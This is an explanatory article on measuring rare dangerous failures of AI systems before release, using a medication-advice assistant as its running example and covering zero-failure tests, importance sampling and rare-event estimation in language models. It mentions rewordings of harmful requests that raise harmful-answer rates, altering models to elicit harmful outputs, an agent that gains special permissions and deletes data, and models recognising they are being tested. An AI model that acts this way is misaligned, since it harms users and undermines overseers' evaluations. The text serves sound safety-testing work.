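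Even a true failure rate of 1% leaves 100 dangerous answers in the pool, and they could all concern the same drug. If the slice consists of 100 equally common kinds of question, an assistant that always fails on one kind and never on the others has a failure rate of 1%. Testing each kind to the same standard would take about 30,000 hard questions, three times as many as the pool contains.

A good assistant can easily fail this test. One that fails on 0.5% of hard questions has a 22% chance of answering 299 of them without a failure, and one that fails on 0.1% has a 74% chance. After one failure, the developer needs 473 hard questions in total to support the same 1% limit, and after two, 628. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while a pass still looks feasible. But testing again after a failure gives a bad assistant another chance to pass. If the developer stops at 299 when there are no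 failures and continues to 473 when there is one, an assistant with a failure rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of all the kinds of failure that haven't yet appeared, the quantity that the Good–Turing estimator approximates. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds no matter when the tester stops. The paper tries it on 4,961 recorded coding sessions, drawing 3,000 at random in each of 1,000 simulated tests. Because the full set of sessions is known, the bound can be compared with the true unseen probability at every step.

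The cases also have to be independent draws from the slice. Three hundred answers to one question about lithium would show how reliably the assistant answers that question, but little about the others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that the counts were of different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Some published figures of 0% don't include the number of cases. If the developer rounded to whole percentages, 0% could mean four failures in a thousand.

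### When the expert makes mistakes

The zero-failure rule assumes that the pharmacist judges every answer correctly. If the pharmacist wrongly marks 1% of good answers as dangerous, a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 questions without a recorded failure. If the pharmacist is wrong on 14% of hard questions, as in earlier examples, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about 42 of the 299.

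The opposite mistake, overlooking dangerous answers, makes a bad assistant look safe. If a pharmacist overlooks 14% of them, the test needs about 348 hard questions instead of 299 to make up for the missed failures. This correction works only if the oversights are random, because adding questions won't reveal a kind of failure that the pharmacist always misses.

Having a second pharmacist review each reported failure removes most of the false alarms at little cost. But if nobody reviews the passes, the second pharmacist can only lower the failure count, sometimes by overturning a real failure. The developer should send a random sample of passes for review, mixed in with the failures. A majority vote alone isn't accurate enough for a 1% limit, because three pharmacists who are each independently wrong 14% of the time would reach the wrong verdict on about 5% of questions. They would also have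 to discuss the disputed answers and check them against the literature, which makes these labels more expensive than ordinary ones.

The developer also has to define a failure before the test begins. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule determines the failure rate, because a stricter judge who counts borderline answers will find more failures. For example, the pharmacist needs to know whether correct advice that omits a warning to see a doctor counts as dangerous. The paper also proves that, below a certain failure rate, finding no harm in a test of limited size is uninformative. A test with 299 questions can hardly distinguish an assistant that fails once in 10,000 hard questions, which passes 97% of the time, from one that fails once in a million, which passes 99.97% of the time.

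### Testing likely failures more often

*Importance sampling* gets more information from each label by testing likely failures more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the share of questions of kind x in use, and f(x) the probability that the assistant fails on one. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x).

If the developer instead picks test questions of kind x with probability Q(x), multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

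p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The developer counts each failure on a question of kind x as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, adds up these weights, and divides the total by the number of test questions to get the average result.

Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers to none of the ordinary questions, 10% of the questions about well-known interactions, and 50% of the questions about obscure ones. The pharmacist labels 1,000 answers.

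| Kind of question | Share in use | Labels | Weight of a failure | Expected failures | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 200 | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-known interaction | 0.9% | 600 | 0.015 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Obscure interaction | 0.1% | 200 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 |

Dividing the weighted total of 1.4 by 1,000 gives 0.14%, the true rate. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 16%. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.012 percentage points, and random sampling would need about 100,000 labels to match that precision.

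If the developer doesn't know about obscure interactions and never tests them, the estimate settles at 0.09%, which is more than a third too low, and further labels only make it look more certain. The estimate is right on average only if Q is above zero for every kind of question on which the assistant can fail.

A very small Q satisfies that condition but can still produce misleading estimates. If only one test question in 1,000 concerns an obscure interaction, a failure on it has a weight of 1 and adds 0.1 percentage points. About 61% of tests would contain no such failure and give an estimate near 0.09%. The rest would give about 0.19% or more. The average across tests is correct, but most developers would get an estimate that is too low and could not tell from their results.

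Drawing a fifth of the test questions at random from ordinary use ensures that no weight exceeds 5, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. But it does little to find such failures, because two hundred random questions have only about an 18% chance of including an obscure interaction.

### Learning where a policy fails

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a model to predict where failures were likely. They gave the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles. Random testing would require at least 100 million miles of driving to rule out an accident rate higher than one per 100 million miles.

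A failure predictor normally needs many examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails. The team got examples from earlier versions of the same policy, saved during training, which failed much more often. This works only if the final policy fails in similar situations. The team then drew random starting conditions, which took almost no effort, and kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk. They ran the policy only from the conditions they kept, and weighted the results as above.

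The tests used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 random runs. By choosing the starting positions that looked riskiest, the method found a fall after about 33 runs, some 3,100 times faster than random testing. For the car, the median speedup was a factor of 198.

The method saved far fewer runs when estimating how often the policy failed, because it had to cover every type of failure instead of finding one. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, it needed 750 runs for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid. Random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000, or 14 and 34 times as many.

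Uesato and colleagues also show that the best Q is proportional to P(x) × √f(x), which resembles Neyman allocation. In the medication example, this would put 80% of labels on well-known interactions, 20% on obscure ones and none on ordinary questions. This split is best only if the developer is right that ordinary questions never produce a dangerous answer. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one, which at worst doubles the number of labels needed.

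A simulator determined what counted as a failure, so each verdict was correct and required no expert time. The pharmacist's labels on an early version of the medication assistant could be used to train a similar predictor, but the pharmacist would still need up to 20 minutes to judge each test result.

### Rare failures in language models

A language model's failures can be rare because dangerous questions are rare, or because the model usually answers a given question well but occasionally answers it badly. Recent methods differ in which of these they measure.

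Jones and colleagues convert each question's probability p of producing a given behaviour to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions. They extend the line to predict the worst question's score in a larger set. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast can change considerably with the choice of test questions.

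In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rare answers to a fixed question. For each of 313 harmful requests, they recorded the answer each model produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

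One way to avoid so much sampling is to adjust the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. Each harmful answer then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is importance sampling over answers instead of questions. Mixing some of the original model into the altered one helps prevent extreme weights.

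In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's own parameters. Training makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. An answer's weight is a product over all its tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes one at a time), so small differences between the models compound. If the altered model makes each of 50 tokens a sixth less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is about 9,100.

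The training signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly. For an agent that might gain special permissions and then delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any deletion command. This also rewards some harmless deletions, which a later check removes. Leaving out some of the ways the failure can happen is much worse than including harmless cases, because the altered model may never produce the failures left out. The estimate can then be far too low even though the observed weights look stable, as in the example with obscure interactions.

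Training also makes the method unsuitable for more common events. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 59 times as much compute as random sampling. But for single-token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, it reduced compute by a factor of more than 800 on average.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study rare inputs by breaking one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. If a tenth of samples pass each of six successive stages, for example, the final event has a probability of one in a million. Earlier methods that searched over inputs often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on which errors do more harm. Their own method had less bias, but an older one that tended to overestimate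 did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. For fatal advice, a method that tends to overestimate is probably safer.

| Source | Events | Accuracy | What decided that the event had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous chemical or biological instructions | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 to 90,000 questions | Mostly the probability of a set sentence or keyword |
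| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, down to about one in 10,000 | Matched random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers | AI judge |
| Yang and colleagues | 319 events, such as a chosen token or profanity, down to one in a billion | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, on average, for 60 of the rarest events | Exact text check or simple classifier |
| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen token as the model's top prediction, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion | Beat the strongest earlier method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third, when over- and underestimates counted about equally | Exact check of the model's output |

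No expert judged the failures in any of these experiments. Reducing 10,000 samples to 500 makes a test practical when the check is automatic, but a pharmacist would need 167 hours to judge 500 answers, which is a quarter of the budget for a single question. An AI could judge them cheaply, but it might share the assistant's errors. These methods are therefore most useful for dangers that a program can recognise, such as a daily dose of methotrexate, and the developer can save the pharmacist's time for the others.

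### Keeping test labels out of training

An assistant that has trained on a test question may have memorised the answer, so a correct answer to that question is weak evidence that it can handle similar ones. Uesato and colleagues saw this when they restarted one of their humanoids from every position that had made it fall during training. It stayed upright each time but still fell from other positions.

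Test labels can also influence the assistant indirectly. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each of which fails on 1% of hard questions, and releases one that passes the 299-question test. If the versions' failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes by luck. The developer should therefore use one set of labels to choose a version and another to test it. Labels used to tune the flagger or set a release threshold should also be kept out of the final test. If the developer repairs a failure that the test revealed, that question becomes training material and should be replaced in the test.

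The simplest way to keep the test clean is to set its questions aside at random before anyone looks for interesting cases. The test's size depends on the failure rate the developer will accept. The table assumes 95% confidence, no observed failures and the 80% flagger, so its limits apply only to the hard questions the flagger catches.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Hard questions needed | Labels on flagged questions | Share of the 2,000 labels |
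|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 210 | 10% |
| 5% | 59 | about 425 | 21% |
| 2% | 149 | about 1,070 | 54% |
| 1% | 299 | about 2,150 | 107% |

A 5% limit seems to be the strictest this budget can reasonably support, because it leaves nearly four fifths of the labels for training and for checking unflagged questions.

Testing takes fewer hours if the pharmacist can spend less time on ordinary questions. Suppose it takes one minute to recognise that a question is ordinary and 20 to judge an answer to a hard one. The test on flagged questions for a 1% limit then takes about 131 hours, or a fifth of the 667 available. A random test for the same limit takes about 600 hours, almost the whole budget, but it also covers the hard questions that the flagger misses.

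### When a passed test expires

A passed test applies only to the version of the assistant and the mix of questions that were tested. A retrained version may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. If each new version needs a fresh test at the 5% limit, four releases use 1,700 of the 2,000 labels.

The developer can reuse some of this work when testing a new version. If the pharmacist wrote down the right answers during the first test, an AI model can flag the new version's answers that differ, and the pharmacist needs to judge only those. This works as long as nobody has used the questions for training or to choose the new version, and the model comparing the answers doesn't miss a dangerous difference.

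The questions users ask can change even if the assistant doesn't. During a heatwave, more people taking lithium become dehydrated, so more users may ask about it. If only the shares of known kinds of question change, the developer can recalculate the importance weights without buying new labels. In the earlier example, if questions about obscure interactions doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the weight of each failure on them would double and the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.14% to 0.19%. Reweighting can't account for a newly approved drug, because the old test contains no questions about it.

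Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could still predict the worst case among unseen requests, but they tested this only on requests from the same set of rewordings. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kinds of question either, and they suggest updating the forecast with real questions during deployment.

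OpenAI uses recent conversations to test each new model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) keep the beginning of a real conversation with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. They use the frequency of undesired behaviour in these replies to estimate how often it will occur after release. OpenAI says it can later check this estimate by taking the same measurements on real traffic.

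Real conversations also reduce the risk that a model will recognise it is being tested, a weakness that Williams and colleagues see in most evaluations. But the conversations come from people who were talking to the old model. If the new medication assistant seems more trustworthy, people may start asking it about problems they used to take to a doctor, and those questions won't appear in the old records. The developer can look for them by having the pharmacist label a small random sample of new questions each month. If the sample includes a kind of hard question that the last test didn't cover, that is a reason to test again, even if the assistant answered it correctly.
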